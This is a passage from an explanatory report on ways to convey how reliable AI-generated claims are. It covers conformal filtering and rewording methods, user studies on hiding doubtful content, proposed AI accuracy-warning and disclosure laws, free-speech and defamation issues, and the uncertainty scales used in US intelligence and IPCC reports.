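PaperTrail is a research tool meant to make this check easier by matching each claim in an answer with a claim in the source. In a study by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (*PaperTrail*, 2026), 26 NASA staff in research roles edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. For one draft, they could question an assistant through PaperTrail, which showed which claims in the assistant's answer were unsupported and which relevant claims from the papers were missing. For the other, they had ordinary citations, which opened a passage from the source when clicked.

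The list of omissions can show readers what an answer left out, which a confidence label can't do. With a suitable source, the list could include the fact that Curie shared her 1903 prize, even if every claim in the answer deserved a 99% label.

With PaperTrail, people's trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they didn't edit the drafts more heavily. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the final texts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. People also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and several complained that the system was slow. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't grade the final texts, so some people may have been right to leave the drafts alone. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that linking every claim to evidence would by itself make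 busy readers check more.

### Conformal filtering

Withholding avoids relying on the reader to check. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns imperfect scores into a guarantee about error rates. The provider first chooses α, the largest acceptable share of answers with an error in them, and then does the following:

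1. Collect n questions as a calibration set. Have the model answer them, divide the answers into claims, score every claim and check it against the facts.
2. For each answer, find the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if there were no false claims. Removing every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
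4. For each new answer, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold and join the rest into readable text.

This example uses nine invented calibration answers, whose highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0, 0, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.81 and 0.93. The new answer is the faulty Curie sentence, with scores of 0.98 for Warsaw, 0.97 for 1867, 0.85 for the Sorbonne and 0.40 for the false claim that she won the physics prize in 1911.

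| Target share of answers without errors | Position k | Threshold | Claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0.35 | All four, including the false one |
| 80% | 8 | 0.81 | Warsaw, 1867, Sorbonne |
| 90% | 9 | 0.93 | Warsaw, 1867 |
| 95% | 10 | None available | None |

At 90%, the filter also removes the true claim about the Sorbonne, because one calibration answer had a false claim that scored 0.93. At 95%, the method requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the only safe course is to remove every claim. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration answers, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

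The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same pool. If the ten answers are ranked by the score of their highest-scoring false claim, the new answer is then equally likely to have any rank. With a target of 80%, there is an 8 in 10 chance that its score is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, in which case the filter removes all its false claims.

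This guarantee covers whole answers, so it is much stricter than a guarantee that 90% of claims are true. If errors are independent, each claim in a 25-claim answer must have a 99.6% chance of being true for the answer to have a 90% chance of containing no errors. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets and questions so, like calibration, it can hold overall but fail for a particular subject. "True" here means accepted as true by the people or software that checked the calibration answers.

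### How much content a filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now an older model. Filtering raised the share of error-free answers from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for real search questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. It kept most of the claims in all three cases.

The losses can be much worse at stricter targets. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that received reference material with each question, and found that high targets often left answers empty or useless. An empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee because it contains no false claims, so they propose also measuring how often anything remains and whether it still answers the question. The guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the calibration set or when they added distracting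 material. A provider would face that mismatch with the calibration set whenever users took up a new subject.

Even a fairly good filter removes more true claims than false ones when errors are rare. If the provider in the earlier example of 40 claims deleted the marked claims, readers would lose an average of 3.8 true claims along with 1.4 false ones, and would never know what they were.

Removing one claim can also make others impossible to follow. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a geometry problem, where the filter deleted one of two expressions for a line's slope but kept the next step, "Setting these equal". The paper's method maps which steps depend on which and removes them in groups. On mathematics problems, it reached 90% factuality under a stricter standard, which also requires each step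 to be supported by the steps before it, and kept at least 80% of the claims. Ordinary answers have similar dependencies, for example when a recommendation rests on an earlier diagnosis.

### Conformal linguistic calibration

A doubtful claim may still contain something useful, such as roughly when an event happened. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, which replaces a claim with a less specific one that is more likely to be true.

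As for semantic entropy, the software collects many replies to the same question, 100 in one of the tests, and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common reply and adds the replies closest to it in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the total. A second model then writes a statement that fits the replies in the set and excludes the others. Suppose that, of 100 replies about when Curie won the physics prize, 60 give 1911, 10 give 1908 and 30 give the correct year, 1903:

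| Share of replies covered | Statement | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | She won it in 1911 | No |
| 70% | She won it between 1908 and 1911 | No |
| 100% | She won it between 1903 and 1911 | Yes |

The software adds 1908 before 1903, although fewer replies give 1908, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. Rewording works here only because some of the replies were right. If all 100 had given 1911, the statement would have stayed specific and false.

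The provider uses a calibration set to decide what share of replies a statement has to cover. With probability at least 1 − α, the calibration produces a setting whose error rate is at most a chosen limit ε. A provider could say, for example, that it is 95% sure that at most 20% of the reworded answers are wrong. As with filtering, this guarantee holds only for questions like those in the calibration set.

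Jiang and colleagues measured a trade-off between factuality and specificity. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose as the statements covered more of the model's replies, and the results on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. When they simply told a model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

A small model trained to do the rewording directly left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level of confidence. For a man named Miguel Díaz, it changed "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994" at a middle level. At a higher level, it gave the uninformative statement that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

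That example shows the weakness of judging rewording by accuracy alone. The researchers changed the grading so that it wouldn't penalize vague answers, which makes sense for testing the guarantee, but they didn't measure whether people could still use the answers. "Between 1903 and 1911" may be enough for someone curious about Curie, but a patient can't act on "a fairly low dose".

### Hiding doubtful content and trust

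Do and Geyer compared highlighting with hiding and rewording in an experiment on 148 employees of their company. Each person read four biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were false on average. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person it described was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article to check. Each group had 27 to 33 people.

| What people saw | Trust (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
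|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False content highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True content highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False content removed and replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False content made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Both ways of hiding false content significantly raised trust compared with the other three versions. People who saw these versions also made significantly more correct judgements than those who saw orange highlights, but the improvement over the original text was not statistically significant. The differences in opening Wikipedia were not significant either.

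The poor result for orange highlights is surprising because the highlights were completely accurate. The researchers based them on human fact-checks instead of a model's confidence scores, so anyone who treated orange as false should have judged every statement correctly. Some people may have taken the colour as emphasis, or relied on the highlights instead of the Wikipedia article without remembering what the highlights covered. The result suggests that accurate marks can fail if readers don't understand them.

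Higher trust was reasonable in this experiment because the texts with hidden content were more accurate. The researchers had also corrected the vague versions by hand. A real filter would miss some errors, especially those stated with confidence, and readers might then trust those errors more because the rest of the answer looked free of errors. Do and Geyer warn against applying their findings to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human checking.

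Laws and providers should therefore target the share of judgements people get right, or better still the quality of their final decisions, rather than trust.

### A certificate for each assertion

Jülich proposes a stricter rule for matters such as politics, law and health. An AI system could assert or deny a claim only if it had a certificate that an auditor could check and the public could challenge. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined" and give the reason.

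In his example, people ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt in leasing out oil reserves. A published standard divides the charge into four parts: he held office, awarded the leases on favourable terms, received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and awarded the leases in exchange for that benefit. At first, records put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, and no official body has found that there was an exchange, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined". Later, a congressional committee reports that there was an exchange, and new records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot can now assert the charge and cite its grounds. Someone who accepts all the evidence can still question who set the threshold at $500,000 and why.

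A confidence score could form part of a certificate but couldn't replace one. Knowing that 95% of similar claims are true doesn't give a citizen any evidence about this secretary that they can dispute. A denial also needs a certificate, because failing to prove that he was corrupt doesn't prove that he wasn't. Jülich shows that a system with a sound certificate for every yes and every no would be a procedure that settles every question in its scope. Where no such procedure exists, the system needs a third answer besides yes and no.

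The main difficulty is applying this to free text. Software would have to identify which claim a sentence makes, and someone would have to decide in advance what evidence is enough for it. Jülich acknowledges he hasn't solved the first problem and suggests limiting systems to templates or tools with fixed kinds of claims, which would rule out most of what people use assistants for. Setting standards of evidence is no easier. A system could certify Curie's 1903 prize from the Nobel Prize's official records, but certifying that she was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne would require showing that no woman had taught there before her.

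Declining to answer also has consequences. If a chatbot keeps answering "Undetermined" about a named person, people may suspect that person of wrongdoing. A benefits office with a legal deadline has to decide a case even if the software can't. Jülich also warns that groups with poor records could get "Undetermined" more often and face delays because of it.

### How the alternatives compare with labels

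| Method | Reader effort | Information lost | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | Interpret the label and decide whether to check | None | Compare many labels with the facts |
| Sources | Open the page and compare it with the claim | None | Check any single citation |
| Withholding | None, unless the reader needs what is missing | Whole claims, some of them true | Check the remaining claims; measuring the loss takes the original answer |
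| Rewording | Little, unless the reader needs the detail | Precision | Check the new claims; measuring the loss takes the original answer |

Of the three alternatives, sources are the easiest for outsiders to check. An auditor needs many labels to judge a labelling system, but anyone can show that a single citation fails to support its claim. Sources can also expose misconceptions that the model states with full confidence. A filter or a rewording program would usually let these through unchanged.

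Withholding and rewording require the least effort from readers, which matters because few of them open links. But a provider can meet an accuracy target by saying less, and readers who see only the final text can't tell how much the provider removed. A rule that allowed either method would need to limit lost content as well as errors, and auditors would need the original answers.

A provider can combine these methods. Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by moving the mouse over it. If the revealed claim came with its confidence label and a link, a reader in a hurry would see only the well-supported claims, and anyone who needed a hidden date could still reveal it and judge whether to use it.

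## What AI disclosure laws require and what the law permits

The nearest precedents for a law on confidence labels are laws that make AI companies disclose whether AI made a piece of content, whether a user is talking to a machine, or how accurate a system is overall. New York nearly required a warning that AI output may be wrong.

| Message | Where | What makes the notice change |
|---|---|---|
| AI made this content | EU, China, California | A different origin |
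| You are talking to a machine | EU, 12 US states | Nothing, while the user stays with the chatbot |
| The output may be wrong | New York bill, vetoed in November 2026 | Nothing |
| How accurate the system is overall | EU, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | A new test or a new version |
| How likely this claim is to be true | Nowhere | Each new claim |

### Notices that AI made the content

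The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, organizations that use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose that AI wrote the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Review doesn't change the text's origin, so this exemption makes sense only if the notice serves partly as a warning about reliability.

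These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Anthropic had set out by August how it would mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. They also contain something close to a graded label. A platform must mark a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if it finds none but the person posting declares that AI made the content, and as suspected AI-generated if it finds only other traces. The grades depend on the kind of evidence, not on a calculated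 probability, and they concern the content's origin rather than its accuracy. They nevertheless show that a legislator can ask companies to express doubt about individual items.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not affect the Curie answer. New York's legislature passed a bill on disclosing AI use in news in June 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*).

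*Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) argues that origin notices only warn viewers that something may be false and create evidence for people who later want to enforce their rights. The notices don't correct inaccurate content, and viewers still have to investigate it, which most won't do. The paper also calls for disclosures to specify which part of a work is synthetic, because a notice on a whole advertisement doesn't show whether AI wrote the jingle or generated a person. The same reasoning supports labelling individual claims instead of whole answers.

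### Notices that the user is talking to a machine

Article 50 also requires providers to ensure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice lets people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". But the notice, like a general warning, gives them no reason to doubt one statement more than another.

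In the United States, 12 states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI. Some states require the notice at the start, and others require it to be repeated during long conversations. Three of the laws are in effect, and nine take effect in 2027.

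Many more bills are pending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states. It sorts the leading bills' provisions under about 20 headings, from age checks to advertising, none of which concerns the accuracy of what a chatbot tells people.

### New York's inaccuracy notice

A New York bill requiring AI accuracy warnings, which Governor Hochul vetoed, is the closest any US state has come to imposing a duty about accuracy. In 2024, Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kirsten Gonzalez, then introduced the bill (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

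The final text, the New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), would have required one fixed notice on the user interface that a system's outputs "may be inaccurate". A company could have owed up to $1,000 for each user who didn't get the notice, or up to $1 billion if it left the notice off a service with a million users in the state. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, the legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026.

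Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026. She objected that it covered every generative AI system in every context, including artistic work not meant as fact, and so might violate free-speech protections. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with her in 2027.

A duty to label factual claims would avoid part of Hochul's objection, because a poem with no claims in it would need no labels. But other objections to the bill would apply more strongly. In its letter asking for the veto, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the bill did not define an "instance" of a missing warning, which could be a session or a single prompt. If every unlabelled claim counted, an answer with 32 claims could cost its provider up to $32,000. CCIA also asked how a voice assistant would display a warning. Labelling every claim would make this problem worse, because listeners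 would tolerate one spoken sentence but not 32 spoken percentages.

CCIA's other practical argument was that people would stop noticing the warning, a risk that Bo and colleagues also raised. This is a good objection to a notice that never changes. It applies less clearly to labels, which give readers new information each time, though a screen full of labels at 97% might have much the same effect. (Parts of the letter addressed an earlier draft, which also covered "inappropriate" output.)

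### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires accuracy figures only for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

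Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. A chatbot answering an ordinary question about Marie Curie is outside this group. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

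Like the 70% label in the example of ten invented claims, an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which outputs are wrong. It also goes to the bank or employer that uses the system rather than the person who reads its output. The closest thing to a confidence label in Article 13 is another provision, which requires information that helps these organizations interpret a system's output. A provider could comply by supplying a score with each result, but the Act doesn't require one.

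### Effects of labels on belief

Origin labels are the only kind of AI disclosure that researchers have tested on large numbers of people. The results differ sharply between images and text.

For Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. The first experiment, in October 2023, compared unlabelled posts with four labels. The second, in December 2023, varied two parts of the label separately: how the image came about, and whether it "could mislead people". Participants did an unrelated task before rating their belief in the post's central claim, so the ratings reflect what stayed with them. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary:

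| Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| Any label, first experiment | −0.21 |
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Any label, second experiment | −0.25 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 56% or 57% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw a label would believe the claim less than a randomly chosen person who saw none. The equivalent figure for high versus low confidence labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment was about 55%. Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they would share or respond to the post.

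Every image in these experiments was misleading, so believing it less was always the right response. An origin label could do harm when the content is true. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a study in which labeling news headlines "AI-generated" made people rate both true and false stories as less accurate, because they assumed AI had made up the whole story.

Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) reports a different result for text. More than 1,500 Americans read a policy argument written by GPT-4o on a subject such as salaries for college athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The labels changed who people thought the author was. They didn't significantly change how much people supported the policy, how accurate they judged the argument to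 be or how willing they were to share it.

The two results are compatible. An image seems to show that an event happened, and learning that AI made it removes that evidence. An argument gives reasons, and their quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. The Stanford researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages, so readers who left their accuracy ratings unchanged weren't overlooking errors.

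Readers infer whether something is true from labels about where it came from, and they react more strongly when the wording mentions falsehood or manipulation. A confidence label, which gives the probability that a claim is true, could therefore influence readers more than an origin label on text. But neither study can show whether readers would believe true claims more and false ones less. The experiments on AI answers are smaller but provide better evidence on that question.

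### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies publish a message as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply a more lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to some commercial disclosures. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerned the terms of his own service. Such a requirement must also be reasonably related to a legitimate aim (in that case, preventing deception) and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

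In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to a notice that California required licensed pregnancy centres to post. Many of the centres opposed abortion, and the notice described free or low-cost state services that included it. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centres' own, and that abortion is a controversial subject. A separate notice for unlicensed centres failed even under *Zauderer*. It was 29 words long, had to appear in up to 13 languages, and could have drowned out a short advertisement.

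Courts have since disagreed about how broadly the lenient test applies to laws that require technology companies to explain their practices. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court reviewed a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the law compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and found the reporting requirement probably unconstitutional.

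A New York law on "hateful conduct" may fare better. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), another appeals court found that the law would fail if it made platforms adopt the state's definition of the term. If platforms could comply by publishing a policy in their own words, *Zauderer* would apply and the law would stand. The judges asked New York's highest court which reading was correct.

The closest precedents for mandatory item-by-item disclosure are Florida and Texas laws that required platforms to explain each decision to remove a user's post. One appeals court found Florida's requirement unduly burdensome because platforms make so many such decisions. Another upheld the Texas requirement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set both rulings aside and told the lower courts to examine whether the explanations would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. Requiring a label on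 every claim would raise the same question on a much larger scale, although software would produce the labels.

### Whether a confidence score is a fact

A state defending a labelling law could argue that a score is a fact about the provider's own product, just as court costs were a fact about the lawyer's service. The software did calculate 0.85 for the Sorbonne claim. If the provider has tested its labels, "about 85% of claims with this label are true" is also a factual statement, and an auditor can disprove it if it is false. The provider would choose the scoring method and the number, so the state wouldn't be telling it what to think about Curie. On the more favourable reading in *Volokh v. James*, the law in that case survives because it leaves that kind of choice to the provider.

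A provider challenging the law could reply that readers take "85%" as a judgement about the world, not as a record of a calculation. Providers can get different scores for the same claim from equally respectable methods, or even from two ways of wording the same request, as Meyer and colleagues found. That makes a score look more like an expert's estimate than a measurement. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), an appeals court rejected a compelled cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about the risk.

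Controversial subjects would also make the law harder to defend. A provider would have to put a number next to claims about the effects of immigration, the safety of a vaccine or the honesty of a senator, as well as claims few people would mind seeing labeled, such as Curie's date of birth. In *NIFLA* the controversial subject mattered even though the notice was accurate. Badly calibrated labels would be even harder to defend, because the state would be forcing companies to publish misleading figures under a law meant to prevent deception.

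A court might also find that *Zauderer* doesn't apply, because the case was about advertising and an answer about Marie Curie isn't an advertisement. Judges haven't settled how much protection AI output deserves.

CCIA goes further in its letter, arguing that courts have allowed compelled warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible". That overstates the test, since the lawyer's notice about court costs had nothing to do with science. The argument is also weak against the New York notice, because ChatGPT already carries a similar warning and hardly anyone disputes that AI output can be wrong. Confidence scores are much easier to dispute. Requiring companies to publish audited error rates for a product would probably be legally safer than requiring a number beside every claim, and a narrow requirement would probably be safer than one that covers politics.

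The EU has no equivalent of the *Zauderer* test, but its laws must not restrict free expression or the freedom to run a business more than necessary. The amendment to the AI Act justifies its ban on apps that create fake nude images on this basis, as a closely tailored measure against serious harm. A labelling duty would need a similar justification, which would be harder to give because the evidence that labels improve readers' decisions is weak.

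### A label as a warning or as evidence

A low-confidence label could protect a provider in court by warning readers that a claim may be false. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the claim had seen warnings about errors and had not believed it. The court also found no proof of negligence, citing OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors.

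If general warnings helped OpenAI, a 35% confidence label beside the embezzlement claim should help more. But a labeled accusation can still do harm. A newspaper that printed "there is a one-in-three chance that he stole the money" could damage the man's reputation, because readers would assume that it had grounds for the estimate.

The same label could also be evidence against the provider. An American public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. A plaintiff could argue that a score of 0.35 is such a doubt, recorded before publication. The provider would reply that software calculating a number isn't a person having doubts, and that nobody at the company had read the answer. Courts have yet to resolve this. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, and there the score looks more damaging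 because the company chose to display the accusation even though its own tool had flagged it.

High-confidence labels carry a different risk. If ChatGPT had marked the embezzlement claim 97%, OpenAI could hardly have argued that a reasonable reader would doubt it. Even with perfect calibration, 3% of claims marked 97% will be false, and some of those will be about real people. That gives providers another reason to understate confidence, at least for claims that could harm someone's reputation, or to withhold such claims altogether, which may well be the better outcome for accusations against named people.

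Some plaintiffs face readers less sceptical than the journalist in the Walters case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI summary that falsely described it as the target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The company blamed the summary for lost customers. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how a German campaign group is funded. Repeating the claim with a low confidence score next to it would not satisfy such an order.

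A confidence label is also a claim that regulators can test. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which sells software to detect AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when tests on general content had found 53%. An AI provider could face a similar complaint if the claims it labeled 98% certain were right only 83% of the time, as GPT-5.6-sol's high-confidence answers were in Sánchez's data-room test. General assurances about quality are much harder to prove wrong. States are already using consumer-protection law against AI companies. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

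*New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. A low confidence score would then matter less as proof of carelessness, though courts might still consider whether it was an adequate warning. The bill was in committee in November 2026.

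### Accuracy under data protection law

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, warnings offer less protection. Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and organizations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct what is wrong. The privacy group noyb has relied on this principle in two complaints about ChatGPT. In the first, filed in Austria in April 2024, ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and noyb said that OpenAI had told him it couldn't correct the date. In the second, filed in Norway in March 2025, ChatGPT had falsely said that a man was convicted of murdering two of his sons, alongside correct details such as his home town.

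Noyb argued that a disclaimer does not excuse false statements of this kind. In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities had similarly found that telling users about ChatGPT's limited reliability helps them avoid misreading its output but isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator is more favourable to labels. The regulator accepts that an AI system's inferences about people needn't always be correct, and advises organizations to record them as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts". A confidence label does almost the same thing. The guidance fits predictions, such as whether a customer will repay a loan, better than claims about the past, because an AI system shouldn't guess at something like whether a man killed his children.

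In the Norwegian case, good labels would have distinguished the man's correct home town from the invented murders, which the general warning couldn't do. They still wouldn't have made the data accurate. The right to correction is an individual right, so a man whom ChatGPT falsely calls a murderer can demand that OpenAI remove the claim, even if it is labeled as 10% likely to be true and the labels are perfectly calibrated overall.

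## Confidence statements and consumer labels required in other fields

American intelligence analysts and the scientists who write UN climate reports must state how sure they are of their main conclusions, and weather forecasters publish a probability of rain every day. Governments have required food labels and chemical warnings for decades, so researchers have been able to measure how consumers and companies respond to them, although these labels and warnings don't express doubt about a statement.

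### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence reports

In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding percentages to the judgements in two of its main series of reports, according to an article published by the CIA. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, according to the National Intelligence University.

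The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the current rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). For each major judgement, analysts should give the likelihood of the event and explain why they are uncertain. They must choose from seven terms, each with its own range of probabilities. The terms run from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), so none of them stands for certainty.

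The directive separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good a basis the analyst has for judging that, including the amount and quality of the sources. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a coup in a closed country a 50% chance with low confidence, because one new report could greatly change the estimate. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." It doesn't define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies used them inconsistently as a result.

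A percentage beside a claim in an AI answer shows only how likely the claim is to be true. One claim might get 60% because good sources disagree about it, and another because the model has seen almost nothing on the subject. A quick search could settle the second claim but probably not the first. Readers in the *U-Lens* study wanted to know why a claim was uncertain, which a single number can't explain.

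AI answers lack most of the conditions that make the directive workable. The directive covers only major judgements, perhaps a handful in each report, whereas a detailed AI answer can contain a few dozen claims. Analysts have annual training and colleagues who review their work, and their readers are officials who can ask what a term meant. The government is also instructing its own staff, so the directive doesn't raise the free-speech questions that a duty on private companies would. The rule against avoiding difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong would carry over well, though, because an AI provider might do this if a law punished errors but not omissions.

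### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also separates likelihood from confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how authors should use the two scales.

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these ratings they judge their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence isn't a probability, so "high confidence" has no percentage attached. If the evidence allows authors to estimate a probability, they can give it as a number or use a likelihood term. Many of the IPCC's terms also appear in Directive 203, but with different meanings:

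| US intelligence | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

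In the invented example, the claim that Marie Curie was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne has a score of 85%. An American intelligence analyst would call that "very likely", but the IPCC would call it only "likely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a finding with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

The guidance defines what a missing label means, and AI answers would need such a definition too. Authors may state a finding as plain fact if the evidence for it is overwhelming. A probability given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

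IPCC authors have years to weigh the evidence, while AI software has seconds. They must also describe in the text how they reached each judgement. But AI labels are easier to test, because an auditor can check most claims in an AI answer now and would have to wait decades to check a forecast that an event is "very likely" in 2090.

### How readers interpret the official terms

Readers often take the official terms to mean a probability much closer to 50% than the authors intended. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 people at an American university read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that its authors had in mind for each. One group saw only the words, a second could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and two more saw a range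 of numbers beside each term, either the official range or a narrower one.

Readers' estimates fell outside the official range 53% of the time when the sentence contained no numbers and 41% of the time when it contained them. The median estimate for "very unlikely", which officially means under 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. For "very likely", the median rose from 86% to 90% with numbers. A quarter of readers thought "very likely" could mean less than 70%.

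If a provider used the IPCC's words without numbers, some readers would think a "very likely" claim was much more doubtful than it was and check it needlessly. Others would give a "very unlikely" claim a one-in-three chance of being true when it was almost certainly false.

Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the test in 24 countries, with more than 10,000 people according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Fordham University reports that most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Adding numbers helped again, but most answers still fell outside the official ranges.

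Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with the terms from Directive 203. In *Verbal probabilities*, 924 people read eight sentences from American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of what each term meant. The overlap in the table compares the reader's range with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

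| Where readers could find the numbers | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
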